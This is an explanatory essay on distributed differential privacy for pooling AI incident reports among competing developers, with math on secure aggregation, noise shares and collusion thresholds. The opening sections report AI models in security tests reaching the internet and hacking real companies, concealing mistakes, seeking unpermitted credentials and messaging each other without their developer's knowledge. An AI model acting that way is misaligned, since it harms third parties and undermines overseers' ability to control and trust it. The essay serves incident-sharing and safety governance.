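# Distributed differential privacy for pooling confidential AI incident reports among competing developers

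## What rival AI developers would pool and what each wants to hide

Distributed differential privacy lets several parties publish a total while each keeps its own figure hidden. Each party adds a share of random noise to its figure, cryptography reveals only the sum, and the noise in the sum obscures what any one party contributed. The question is whether a handful of rival companies that build frontier AI models ("developers") could use this method to learn from one another's accidents. They would pool incident reports, which are records of an AI system causing or nearly causing harm. The reports may contain coded fields, free text or both.

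### The disclosures of 2026

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose model was driving the agent. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the attack came from GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, during a cybersecurity test for which OpenAI had lowered their safeguards.

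After that announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own logs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model reached the open internet and broke into a real organization's systems. The earliest was in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the security firm whose test environments Claude was using, noticed at the time. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

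Irregular also tests models for Anthropic's competitors. It warned OpenAI on July 29, and on August 4 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had attacked a real website during one of Irregular's exercises, along with a separate case from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Meta made a similar disclosure on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In mid-September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributed the episode to human error in the test's setup.

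In September, Anthropic also reported a fourth intrusion, from January, which its first search had missed. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). In these, models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to public websites.

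The dates show roughly how much sooner a developer can find its own incidents after learning of a rival's. Anthropic's April intrusion went undetected for about three months and its January one for about seven. After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic found the first three cases in three days. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. After the first case became public, developers quickly found others that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

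Anthropic needed to know only that OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. It did not need the technical details, because those models had used a previously unknown software vulnerability, while Claude had used a connection that someone left open by mistake.

The warning OpenAI received from Irregular was much more specific. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the main problem to one test scenario, in which the fictional target company shared its name with a real web domain. Irregular says models targeted the real company in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. That rarity is an argument for pooling. As a rough calculation, if the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and runs are independent, a developer with 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no cases, while five such developers together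 have less than a 1% chance of seeing none.

However, a developer can only report what it has found, and in April Anthropic had found nothing. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes agents using an internal software store to message one another in May and compromising the same store in early July, which caused an outage. But Fortune (2026) reported that the models messaged one another without the company's knowledge. A pool in the spring of 2026 would therefore probably have contained little about these failures. It would have become useful once one member noticed something, and could then have saved the others months.

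### Why developers keep reports to themselves

Developers seem to share very little with each other. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even where a rival's model could plausibly have the same weakness, and they name competitive incentives as a reason. This evidence is fairly weak because the survey covers flaws reported by outsiders and relies largely on forms and published policies. It could easily have missed quiet exchanges between security teams or through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

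The motives for silence are easier to document, and reputation is the obvious one. Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular, but Gold's CNN story, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, opened by adding Meta to a list of companies with agents "going rogue". Two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter that called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and pressed for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. Google was the last of the four to confirm, but waiting did not spare it bad press. TechSpot added in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that the company had kept quiet for months.

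Developers also fear the legal consequences of reporting. A report that a model took credentials from a third party's server comes close to an admission, and a plaintiff or regulator may ask for it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, count liability among the legal barriers to sharing, along with contracts and antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act, a 2026 law on frontier models, gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. Existing rules also do not reliably require disclosure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials judged the Hugging Face breach to fall below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, and that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. A pool would therefore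 depend on voluntary reports for many of the most important cases, so developers' fears about reporting matter a great deal.

Reports also reveal commercial information. Anthropic disclosed in its July post that it was testing an internal research model, and in its September post it rated that model roughly level with Claude Mythos 5 in capability. OpenAI's disclosures mentioned an unreleased model from its Astra family. A competitor trying to guess the next release would want to know all of this, along with how many tests a company runs and on what. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about research collaborations, where institutions often need to protect their participation, strategy or technical capability, which no single record contains.

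Finally, an incident report can show readers how to repeat the incident. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of flaws attracts people who want to exploit those not yet fixed, and Gekker and colleagues say any shared system should be protected as a high-value asset. Disclosure can also endanger outsiders. Anthropic initially promised to release just one lightly redacted transcript from its three incidents and held back the rest to protect the organizations that Claude had attacked. Irregular, which could see incidents at several developers, waited to publish its findings until the relevant customers had made their own announcements.

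### A table of counts or a library of reports

"Shared incident database" can mean a table of counts or a library of full reports. In the table, each row is a category, such as "model reached the internet from a sealed test", and each cell holds the total for all developers over a quarter or a year. In the library, a developer's staff could read what the model did, which test scenario was at fault and how the reporting company fixed it.

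Distributed differential privacy works on sums, so it directly serves only the table of counts. Narratives can't be summed, and while a count stays useful with a small random error added, there is no simple equivalent of that error for a paragraph.

The table could still be useful, because the July episode suggests that a bare signal in the right category can be enough to start a search, and a search found the Claude intrusions. But OpenAI could not have learned from a count which scenario to switch off. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged OpenAI to publish far more about the Hugging Face breach so that others could learn from it. She was asking for the kind of material that belongs in a library. Irregular itself wants a carefully tailored framework in place before anyone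 shares evidence such as model transcripts.

Even a table needs an agreed way of counting, and the field lacks one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that some definitions of an incident include near misses and others require actual harm. It also lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The counts in the Irregular cases depend on the answer. Irregular regards the later disclosures by its customers as the same underlying issue that one of them first made public on July 30. Anthropic's first post reported three incidents made up of six runs, four of which attacked the same organization. Depending on the rule, Anthropic's entry in the table could be 3 or 6, and an industry-wide table could count the shared fault once in total or once for each affected customer. If five developers each apply their own rule,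 the total means very little, even if the cryptography works well.

### Why an exact total is unsafe

Even if the developers agree on a rule, a total from only a few contributors reveals a lot about them, though it names no company.

Take an invented example in which five developers had 3, 0, 4, 1 and 7 incidents in some category. The published total is 15. If the first four show each other their figures, they know that they account for 8, and 15 − 8 leaves exactly 7 for the fifth. In general, when n developers publish an exact total T, any n − 1 of them can recover the last figure:

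$$x_n = T - (x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{n-1})$$

Encrypting the individual figures doesn't prevent this, because the published total itself reveals the information. Three of the five developers can also combine their counts and subtract them from the total to get the sum of the other two. If that sum is zero, they know both figures. A single developer can subtract its own count to learn the highest count any rival could have. If a sixth company joins and submits figures for a period whose total the other five have already published, the difference between the old and new totals is the sixth company's count.

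Even without collusion, an observer can use what they already know in place of a colluding partner's data. Press reports are the most obvious source of such auxiliary information. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had run a pool in 2026, all four had filed their intrusions from Irregular's tests by late July, and the pool had published an exact total. By August 5 the first three had gone public. If their announcements were complete and used the pool's counting rule, any newspaper reader could have subtracted their numbers from the total and learned Google's about six weeks before Google confirmed anything.

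### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy deals with subtraction by making the published total slightly wrong, in a random and carefully measured way. Let D be the full set of reports and M the procedure that counts them, adds noise and publishes the result. Let D′ be the same set with one protected unit's data changed. For the moment the protected unit is a single incident report, and changing it means adding it or taking it out. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

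$$\Pr(M(D)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

The result is almost equally likely whether or not the incident is in the data. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one unit can change the probability of any result, so smaller values mean more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for that limit to fail. δ must be very small because a procedure that published each report in full with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 100 reports and δ = 0.01, that procedure would expose one report on average.

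The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity, Δ, the most that one protected unit can change the published total. If each incident adds one to a single cell of the table, Δ is 1. If the developers count runs instead of incidents, a case like Anthropic's attack in four runs changes the total by 4, so Δ must be at least 4.

A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The probability density at a distance z from the true total is proportional to e^(−|z|ε/Δ). Changing one unit moves the true total by at most Δ, so the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which satisfies the inequality above with δ = 0. Other kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, require a δ greater than zero.

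The figures below follow from these formulas for Δ = 1. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a particular incident happened, the last column shows how high the published count could raise that probability.

| ε | Noise scale (Δ/ε) | Range that covers 95% of the noise | Highest probability after seeing the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | ±30 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | ±6 | 62% |
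| 1 | 1 | ±3 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.33 | ±1 | 95% |

An ε of 1 looks tolerable for the example total of 15, because the published figure will usually lie between 12 and 18. It looks worse for the numbers that developers disclosed in 2026. Google confirmed intrusions at three companies, and Anthropic has reported a total of four incidents. If 40 incidents were spread over 20 categories, the average category would hold 2, and its published figure would usually be off by up to 3 either way. Because the noise is the same size whether a category holds 2 incidents or 2,000, the method suits large populations much better than small ones.

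In return, the guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows. If ε = 1 and the published total is 16.3, the four developers who pooled their figures can subtract their 8 incidents and get 8.3 for the fifth, whose true count is 7. They cannot tell with any confidence whether it had 6 incidents or 7, but they can be nearly certain that it had at least one, because the result is about 1,100 times as likely under 7 as under 0 (a factor of e for each incident). Noise scaled to one incident therefore hides only one incident, and a company that wants to hide its whole record needs a much larger Δ. The protection also weakens if the same incident enters two published tables, because the ε values add up.

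All of this assumes that someone adds the noise and keeps it secret. In the simplest arrangement, a trusted curator collects the true figures, but then sees everything the developers wanted to hide from each other. Giving the job to one of the five developers is no better, because that company could subtract the noise it added and recover the exact total. In the distributed version, each developer adds part of the noise and none knows all of it.

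A search of the research literature found no published design that applies this idea to AI incidents. An agenda by Gekker and colleagues lists "privacy-preserving incident sharing mechanisms" among its proposed projects, and the experts they consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the security priorities they considered. Three of the agenda's authors, including the lead author, work at Irregular. Its single sentence on these mechanisms mentions anonymization, aggregation and access control, but does not specify who would add the noise or how many participants would have to be honest.

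## How participants add noise together while the total stays encrypted

Usually, every participant adds some of the noise. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data* (Shi, Chan and colleagues, 2011) describes how this works for an aggregator that wants to track the total weekly sales revenue of n companies that trust neither the aggregator nor one another. Each company adds random noise to its own revenue, encrypts the result and uploads it. The aggregator can decrypt the noisy total but no single company's figure. The same protocol would fill one cell of the developers' table if they submitted quarterly incident counts instead of weekly revenue.

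*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) had already presented an interactive version. Participants split their figures into shares and distribute them, check together that every figure lies in the allowed range, generate the noise jointly, and reconstruct only the noisy sum. This works if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty, even if the faulty ones break the rules in arbitrary ways. However, everyone has to be online and exchange several rounds of messages for every total. Shi and colleagues had large cloud services in mind, so after the setup their participants each send one message per period without contacting each other. This convenience matters less to five companies, which could easily arrange a joint computation once a quarter.

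The 2011 pattern is still in use. *DisAgg* (2026) defines distributed differential privacy as secure aggregation combined with a share of noise from each participant. In *Counting on Dummies* (2026), participants also add shares of Gaussian noise before a secure aggregation protocol sums their data.

### Keys that sum to zero

During setup, a dealer picks n + 1 random secret keys that add up to zero. All the arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock. The dealer gives one key to the aggregator and one to each of the n participants. A dealer who kept a copy of the keys could decrypt everything, so the developers would need either a dealer they trust or a joint computation that produces the keys without showing anyone the full set. Shi and colleagues allow both. The developers have to repeat the setup whenever one joins or leaves, which is tolerable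 for a small and fairly stable group.

In every period, the keys yield a fresh set of masks ρ₀, ρ₁, …, ρₙ, which also sum to zero. Participant i takes its true figure xᵢ, adds its noise rᵢ and its mask ρᵢ, and sends the result. The aggregator adds up the messages and its own mask ρ₀:

$$c_i = x_i + r_i + \rho_i, \qquad \rho_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i + r_i)$$

The masks cancel and the noise does not. Here is an invented example with three developers, in which numbers wrap around at 100 and the aggregator's mask is 17:

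| Developer | True count | Noise | Noisy count | Mask | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +2 | 5 | 62 | 67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 3 | 86 | 89 |

The four masks add up to 200, which wraps around to 0. The messages add up to 191, and the aggregator's 17 brings this to 208, which wraps around to 8. The true total is 7.

The aggregator can't learn anything about A's noisy count from A's message of 67 alone. A's mask was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so every possible noisy count fits the message equally well. Adding two of the three messages doesn't help, because the third developer's mask is still missing from the sum. For the same reason, the aggregator can't decrypt any total if one developer doesn't send a message.

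But if B and C tell the aggregator their noisy counts, it can subtract 0 and 3 from 8 to get 5, A's noisy count. Only A's own noise of +2 then protects its true count. If A had drawn noise of 0, as B did, B and C would have its exact count.

The masks have to be new each time. If A used 62 again in the next quarter and sent 69, anyone who saw both messages would know that its noisy count had risen by 2. Shi and colleagues avoid a new round of dealing by deriving each period's masks from the original keys. They work in a mathematical group in which raising an element to a power is easy but finding the power afterwards is very hard. A public function H turns the period number τ into an element of the group, and participant i, whose key is sᵢ, sends

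$$c_i = g^{\,x_i + r_i}\cdot H(\tau)^{s_i}$$

where g is a public element. The aggregator multiplies all the messages together, along with H(τ) raised to its own key. Since the keys add up to zero, the H(τ) terms multiply to 1, and what remains is g raised to the noisy total. The aggregator then tries possible totals until one fits. This would be hopeless for very large numbers, but incident counts are small. On the desktop computers of 2011, Shi and colleagues estimated 0.3 milliseconds per attempt, so a search through a thousand possible totals would have taken 0.3 seconds.

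They also describe a variant that seems better suited to a group of equals. If the aggregator's key is zero and the messages are public, anyone can compute the noisy total, so the developers don't have to rely on an aggregator to report it correctly.

Shi and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker learns nothing beyond the noisy total, apart from what follows from that total and from colluders' data. The proof makes the standard assumption that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, and it treats H as a perfectly random function. It also requires each participant to encrypt only once per period, which could be awkward for incident reports because developers may need to correct earlier counts. Anthropic would have had to do so, since its first search missed its January intrusion. If a developer sends a corrected figure for the same quarter, anyone can divide one message by the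 other, which cancels the mask and exposes the difference between the two noisy counts. To avoid this, a pool would probably have to record each incident in the quarter when the developer found it.

### The formal guarantee

The definition of differential privacy for a trusted curator assumes that nobody else knows any of the noise. Shi and colleagues change this definition because here every participant knows its own share of the noise, and some may reveal theirs.

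Let x and y be two lists of the participants' figures that differ in one participant's entry, and let T(x) and T(y) be the corresponding noisy totals. Let C be the set of compromised participants and r_C the noise they added. The scheme is (ε, δ)-distributed differentially private with honest fraction γ if, for all such x and y, every set S of possible totals, and every C that leaves at least γn participants honest,

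$$\Pr\big(T(x)\in S \mid r_C\big)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big(T(y)\in S \mid r_C\big)+\delta$$

The new part is the condition on r_C, which treats the compromised participants' noise as known, so only the honest participants' noise protects the data. The inequality must hold for every sufficiently large honest group because nobody knows in advance who will collude. With five developers and γ = 0.6, for example, it must hold for all ten possible groups of three honest companies, as well as for the larger groups. The developers have to agree on how many of them are honest, but not on which ones.

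Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2018), in *Distributed Private Data Analysis*, limit the number of participants who may collude rather than specifying the fraction who are honest. They require privacy against every coalition of up to t participants, where t = n − γn when γn is a whole number. In the example, t is 2.

The guarantee depends heavily on γ. If three of the five developers collude when the scheme assumed at most two, the definition guarantees the other two no protection, although some noise may remain. The guarantee also applies to each period separately. Because ε and δ add up over releases, a developer that wants to hide its general incident rate loses some protection every quarter, even if each incident enters only one count. The definition limits only what others can infer about a developer's figure and does not ensure that the figure is true.

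*Skellam Mixture Mechanism* (Bao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), however, uses "distributed differential privacy" for a setting in which all participants follow the protocol and none collude. That assumption may be reasonable for thousands of phones training a shared model, but it ignores much of the problem for a few rival companies. A developer considering such a system should therefore ask for the value of γ or t first.

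### How much noise each participant adds

The noise in this scheme comes from the symmetric geometric distribution, a whole-number version of the Laplace distribution. With α = e^(ε/Δ), the probability of drawing the whole number k is

$$\Pr(k)=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}\,\alpha^{-|k|}$$

For ε = 1 and Δ = 1, a draw is 0 about 46% of the time, +1 and −1 about 17% each, and +2 and −2 about 6% each. The encryption needs whole numbers. Bao and colleagues also prefer whole numbers because computers only approximate continuous noise, and earlier work showed that attackers can exploit the approximation to recover the data.

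A single draw from this distribution is enough to protect everyone, as long as the coalition doesn't know what it was, so one company can't make it for the whole group. If every company makes a full draw, however, the noise piles up. Shi and colleagues let chance decide. In their Algorithm 1, each participant makes a draw with probability β and otherwise adds nothing, where

$$\beta=\min\left\{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma n},\;1\right\}$$

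With 1,000 participants, at least half of them honest, and δ = 10⁻⁶, β is about 2.8%. If everyone follows the rules, about 28 participants add noise and the rest submit their exact figures under encryption. If only 500 are honest, the probability that none of them adds noise is just under one in a million.

The proof of privacy builds on that last observation. Suppose first that at least one honest participant makes a draw, and hold everything else in the total fixed. As with Laplace noise, changing one participant's figure then changes the probability of any published total by a factor of at most α^Δ = e^ε. Now let B be the event that no honest participant makes a draw. Because there are at least γn of them,

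$$\Pr(B)\;\le\;(1-\beta)^{\gamma n}\;\le\; e^{-\beta\gamma n}\;=\;\delta$$

when β is below 1, and Pr(B) = 0 when β equals 1. Putting the two cases together,

$$\begin{aligned}\Pr(T(x)\in S\mid r_C)&\le \Pr(T(x)\in S,\ \text{not }B\mid r_C)+\Pr(B)\\&\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(T(y)\in S,\ \text{not }B\mid r_C)+\delta\\&\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(T(y)\in S\mid r_C)+\delta\end{aligned}$$

which is the definition.

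δ therefore limits the probability that the honest participants add no noise at all. If they add none, a coalition can subtract its own contributions and get the exact sum of everyone else's figures. The coalition wouldn't know that the sum was exact, but it would still have a figure that a company wanted to hide.

Shi and colleagues also limit the error. With probability at least 1 − η, the total noise satisfies

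$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right|\;\le\;\frac{4\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\frac{2}{\eta}}$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is of order (Δ/ε)√(1/γ). The number of participants doesn't appear, so a pool of a million would have the same absolute error as a pool of a thousand, and a much smaller relative error. Halving the honest fraction γ raises the error by only about 41%.

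In the example with 1,000 participants, and with ε and Δ both equal to 1, the formula gives a 95% range of about ±40 for the noise. This is rather pessimistic, since calculating directly from the variances gives a standard deviation of 7.1 and a 95% range of about ±14.

The theorem has conditions, and one of them matters a great deal for AI developers. The number of honest participants, γn, must be at least ln(1/δ). For δ = 10⁻⁶ that means 14 honest participants, which is more than a handful of developers can supply. (The others are that Δ is at least ε/3 and that ln(2/η) is at most ln(1/δ)/γ, which are easy to meet.)

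### Why the scheme needs both encryption and noise

Encryption without noise would still reveal the exact total, and anyone who knew some of the contributions could subtract them to learn about the rest. Beimel and colleagues point out that secure computation can produce a result without leaking anything else, but somebody still has to decide whether the result itself is safe to reveal.

Noise can protect the developers without encryption, but more of it is needed. If the aggregator sees each noisy figure separately, each company must add enough noise to protect its own figure. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026) note in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* that if n participants add independent noise this way, the expected squared error of the sum is n times what it would be with a trusted curator. Beimel and colleagues prove that this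 is close to unavoidable if each participant sends a single message and the guarantee doesn't rest on cryptographic assumptions, because the error must then be at least of order √n/ε.

The following figures are calculated for 1,000 participants with ε = 1, Δ = 1 and geometric noise. The encrypted version uses δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of the noise | Who could see or recover exact figures |
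|---|---|---|
| A trusted curator adds one draw | 1.4 | The curator |
| Everyone encrypts, half assumed honest | 7.1 | Nobody, while the assumptions hold |
| Nobody encrypts, everyone adds a full draw | 43 | Nobody |

Encryption therefore cuts the error by a factor of six in this case. The reduction depends on the number of participants, because encryption lets each of them add only a share of the noise.

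Pathegama and colleagues show that noise can replace encryption if the participants coordinate it. They prove that suitably correlated noise gets arbitrarily close to the curator's accuracy even when the server sees every noisy figure. They leave open how participants would generate such noise securely and efficiently, and suggest building on secure aggregation. The masks in the three-developer example are an extreme case of correlated noise, since each hides a figure completely and together they cancel.

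Much of the gap between 1.4 and 7.1 comes from the coin flips. In the example, the expected number of honest draws must be about 14 to make it almost certain that at least one honest participant adds noise. Later designs usually have every participant add a small amount instead. Gaussian noise suits this because the sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. If a total needs noise with variance σ² and at least γn participants are honest, each participant can add noise with variance σ²/(γn). The honest participants' noise then has a total variance of at least σ², even after a coalition subtracts its own. Beimel and colleagues give an example in which half of the participants can pool their noise and the rest still provide enough.

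Geometric noise can be split similarly. *Optimizing Differential Privacy in Federated Analytics under Known Input Distributions*, by Alborch, Athanasiou and Reisert, uses this property for subsidiaries of one corporate group that report staff statistics to their parent company. Each subsidiary adds its part of the noise, and a secure computation releases only the noisy total. This is one of the closer parallels to a pool of developers because the participants are companies, but the noise is meant to protect individual employees, and the subsidiaries are not rivals trying to hide their totals from each other.

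### Publishing a whole table

The developers might want a table of many related counts, such as the number of incidents in each category, the number that caused actual harm, and subtotals for each type of model. They could run the protocol once for each count, but the same incident would then be included in several totals and lose some privacy protection each time.

*Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for this problem called the High-Dimensional Matrix Mechanism. Adding noise directly to the requested counts may not give the most accurate results, so the method looks for a set of measurements to add noise to, called a strategy, from which it can reconstruct all the counts with as little total error as possible.

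Suppose the developers want counts for four categories and an overall total. Let v be the variance of the Gaussian noise needed when an incident changes only one published number by one.

- If they add noise to all five numbers separately, every incident changes two of them, so each number needs noise of variance 2v. The expected squared errors add up to 10v.
- If they add noise only to the four categories and sum the results to get the total, each category has variance v and the total has 4v, which makes 8v altogether.
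- If they measure the four categories and 0.56 times the total, and then find the five counts that best fit these measurements, the sum falls to about 6.9v.

These calculations use an invented table, and the gain is fairly small because the table is small. The method matters more with hundreds or thousands of overlapping counts.

The distributed version works because every step before the noise consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Each participant lists its own incidents as a vector xᵢ, with one entry for every possible combination of the coded fields. The server sends out the strategy as a matrix A. Since

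$$A(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n)=Ax_1+Ax_2+\dots+Ax_n$$

each participant can compute its own measurements and add its share of the noise, and secure aggregation then sums the results. The server decodes the noisy sum and reconstructs the requested table from it. The masks in this system come from random numbers that participants share with one another, so it doesn't need a dealer who hands out keys that sum to zero.

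Sedimo and colleagues use a whole-number version of Gaussian noise. Written with the honest fraction γ, and leaving aside a scaling step that turns fractions into whole numbers, each participant adds noise with variance

$$\frac{\Delta_2^2}{2\rho\,\gamma n}$$

to each measurement. Here Δ₂ is the sensitivity of the whole list of measurements, taken as the length of the vector by which it can change, and ρ is a privacy parameter from a related definition. If everyone adds their share, the total variance is 1/γ times what a curator would use, so the typical error again grows with √(1/γ). When 30% of participants may be corrupt, it is about 20% higher than with a trusted curator.

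The guarantee also holds against a malicious server that colludes with corrupt participants, provided a majority of participants are honest. The server can still announce a false result, but it can't weaken anyone's privacy by sending out a badly chosen strategy, because participants calculate Δ₂ themselves.

Small counts remain a problem. Sedimo and colleagues convert ρ into the usual parameters with the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ρ is about 0.017. Even if every developer is honest and each incident enters only one cell, every cell gets noise with a standard deviation of about 5.4, or a 95% range of roughly ±10. A category with two incidents would look much like an empty one. A smarter strategy can reduce the noise needed to publish overlapping counts, but it doesn't help with a table of separate categories.

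Computing time, by contrast, should not be a concern. Sedimo and colleagues simulated the protocol on one machine, using thousands of counting queries based on the US census. With 100 participants it took 2.9 seconds with protection against malicious behavior, and with 3,000 it took 42 seconds. In tests with 1,000 participants, of whom up to 5% might be corrupt, the accuracy was close to that of a trusted curator, and the error was about a tenth of what it would be if each participant protected its data alone. They did not simulate any group smaller than 100.

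## What a collusion threshold costs when there are only a few developers

A pool of five developers is far smaller than the groups researchers usually design these protocols for. Two colluding companies would make up 40% of the pool. The coin flips that limit the noise among a thousand participants also no longer work at this size. Other kinds of noise avoid most of the problem, and guarding against colluders then increases the error by a moderate amount that the developers can calculate in advance.

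### Why coin flips fail in a small group

The error bound that Shi and colleagues prove requires at least ln(1/δ) honest participants, or 14 for δ = 10⁻⁶. A pool of five developers can't meet that requirement even if all five are honest. If the honest fraction γ is 0.6, the pool would need at least 24 members.

The privacy guarantee still holds with only five developers, but β, the probability that a developer adds a random draw of noise, reaches its maximum of 1, so all five would add one every quarter. With ε and Δ both equal to 1, the total noise would have a standard deviation of 3.0, compared with 1.4 for a single draw.

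One honest company's noise draw is enough for the privacy guarantee, so each company is protected even if the other four collude. A pool that only wanted protection against two colluders would still have to add enough noise to protect against four.

Having each developer draw noise less often is not a realistic solution. If each of three honest developers flipped a fair coin to decide whether to draw, there would be a one in eight chance that none of them added any noise. To reduce that chance to one in a million, each would have to draw noise with probability 99%, which would avoid only about 1% of the draws. The simulations in the 2011 paper don't apply here because they assume that nobody colludes and allow a δ as high as 0.1.

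### Noise that divides into equal shares

Later designs that give every participant a small share of the noise avoid this problem. They need a noise distribution that can be produced by adding independent, identically distributed shares. Statisticians call a distribution infinitely divisible if this works for any number of shares.

Pagh and Stausholm (2021) explain in *Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* that the Laplace distribution and its whole-number counterpart, the geometric distribution, have this property. They add that the method tolerates dropouts if the size of each share is based on the smallest number of participants who will fully take part. The same rule handles colluders, because they can subtract their own noise, leaving no more protection than if they had added none.

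With Gaussian noise, each developer adds 1/h of the variance σ² needed to hide an incident, where h is the number of developers assumed honest.

Geometric noise takes an extra step. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy*, list designs that build it from negative binomial pieces. To see why this works, let q = e^(−ε/Δ). Symmetric geometric noise is the difference between two independent draws from a one-sided distribution, in which each whole number k from 0 upwards has probability (1 − q)qᵏ. The generating function of this one-sided distribution, a power series with the probabilities as its coefficients, is

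$$G(z)=\frac{1-q}{1-qz}$$

A negative binomial distribution with parameter r has the generating function G(z)ʳ, where G(z) is the generating function of the one-sided distribution. Adding independent variables multiplies their generating functions, so the sum of h independent draws with r = 1/h has exactly the one-sided distribution. Each developer therefore makes two such draws and submits the difference as its noise.

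For h = 3 and ε = 1, a developer's noise share is zero about 75% of the time. The guarantee still holds with δ = 0 because the three shares together follow the geometric distribution exactly, so a total noise of 0 is only e times as likely as a total noise of 1. If each developer instead flips a coin to decide whether to add noise, the chance that nobody adds any makes a total of 0 more likely than that, and δ has to cover the excess.

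For a single count, geometric noise is also much smaller. Fu and Wang give the standard formula for Gaussian noise when ε is below 1:

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

With Δ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε just under 1, this gives a standard deviation of 5.3. A more exact calculation gives about 4.2, still three times the 1.4 for geometric noise. By the same calculation, Gaussian noise is better once a protected unit can change about nine cells of the table by one each. A single incident normally changes one cell, so geometric shares suit a pool whose protected unit is the incident.

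### The price of each additional colluder

The shares must be large enough for the worst case, so the total contains more noise than necessary when everyone follows the rules. All n developers add σ²/h, which makes the variance of the total

$$n\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{h}=\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{h}$$

The standard deviation is therefore √(n/h) times what a trusted curator would need. This holds for both Gaussian and geometric noise, and for any ε.

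The table applies it to five developers, with h = 5 − t. The last two columns assume geometric noise with ε = Δ = 1. The final column gives the probability that a category with two incidents has a published count of zero or less, and so appears to have none.

| Colluders tolerated (t) | Developers assumed honest (h) | Share of σ² each adds | Multiplier √(n/h) | Standard deviation of the total noise | Chance that two incidents look like none |
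|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20% | 1 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 1.12 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 1.29 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 1.58 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 2.24 | 3.0 | 29% |

Protecting against one colluder adds 12% to the error, while raising the threshold from three colluders to four adds 41%. With coin flips, the error would match the table's bottom row whatever threshold the developers chose. For a pool that tolerates two colluders, adding equal shares of noise cuts the total noise by 42%.

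The threshold matters less than ε. Raising t from 1 to 4 doubles the noise, whereas lowering ε from 3 to 1 quadruples it. At ε = 3 and t = 2, the published count would be exactly right about 85% of the time, but an ε of 3 gives a single incident little protection.

### Why a pool can't assume that nobody subtracts noise

The first row of the table isn't a realistic option if the developers can read the result, even though its total is as accurate as a trusted curator's. Each developer knows the noise it added and can subtract it without anyone's help, so even one curious developer counts as a coalition.

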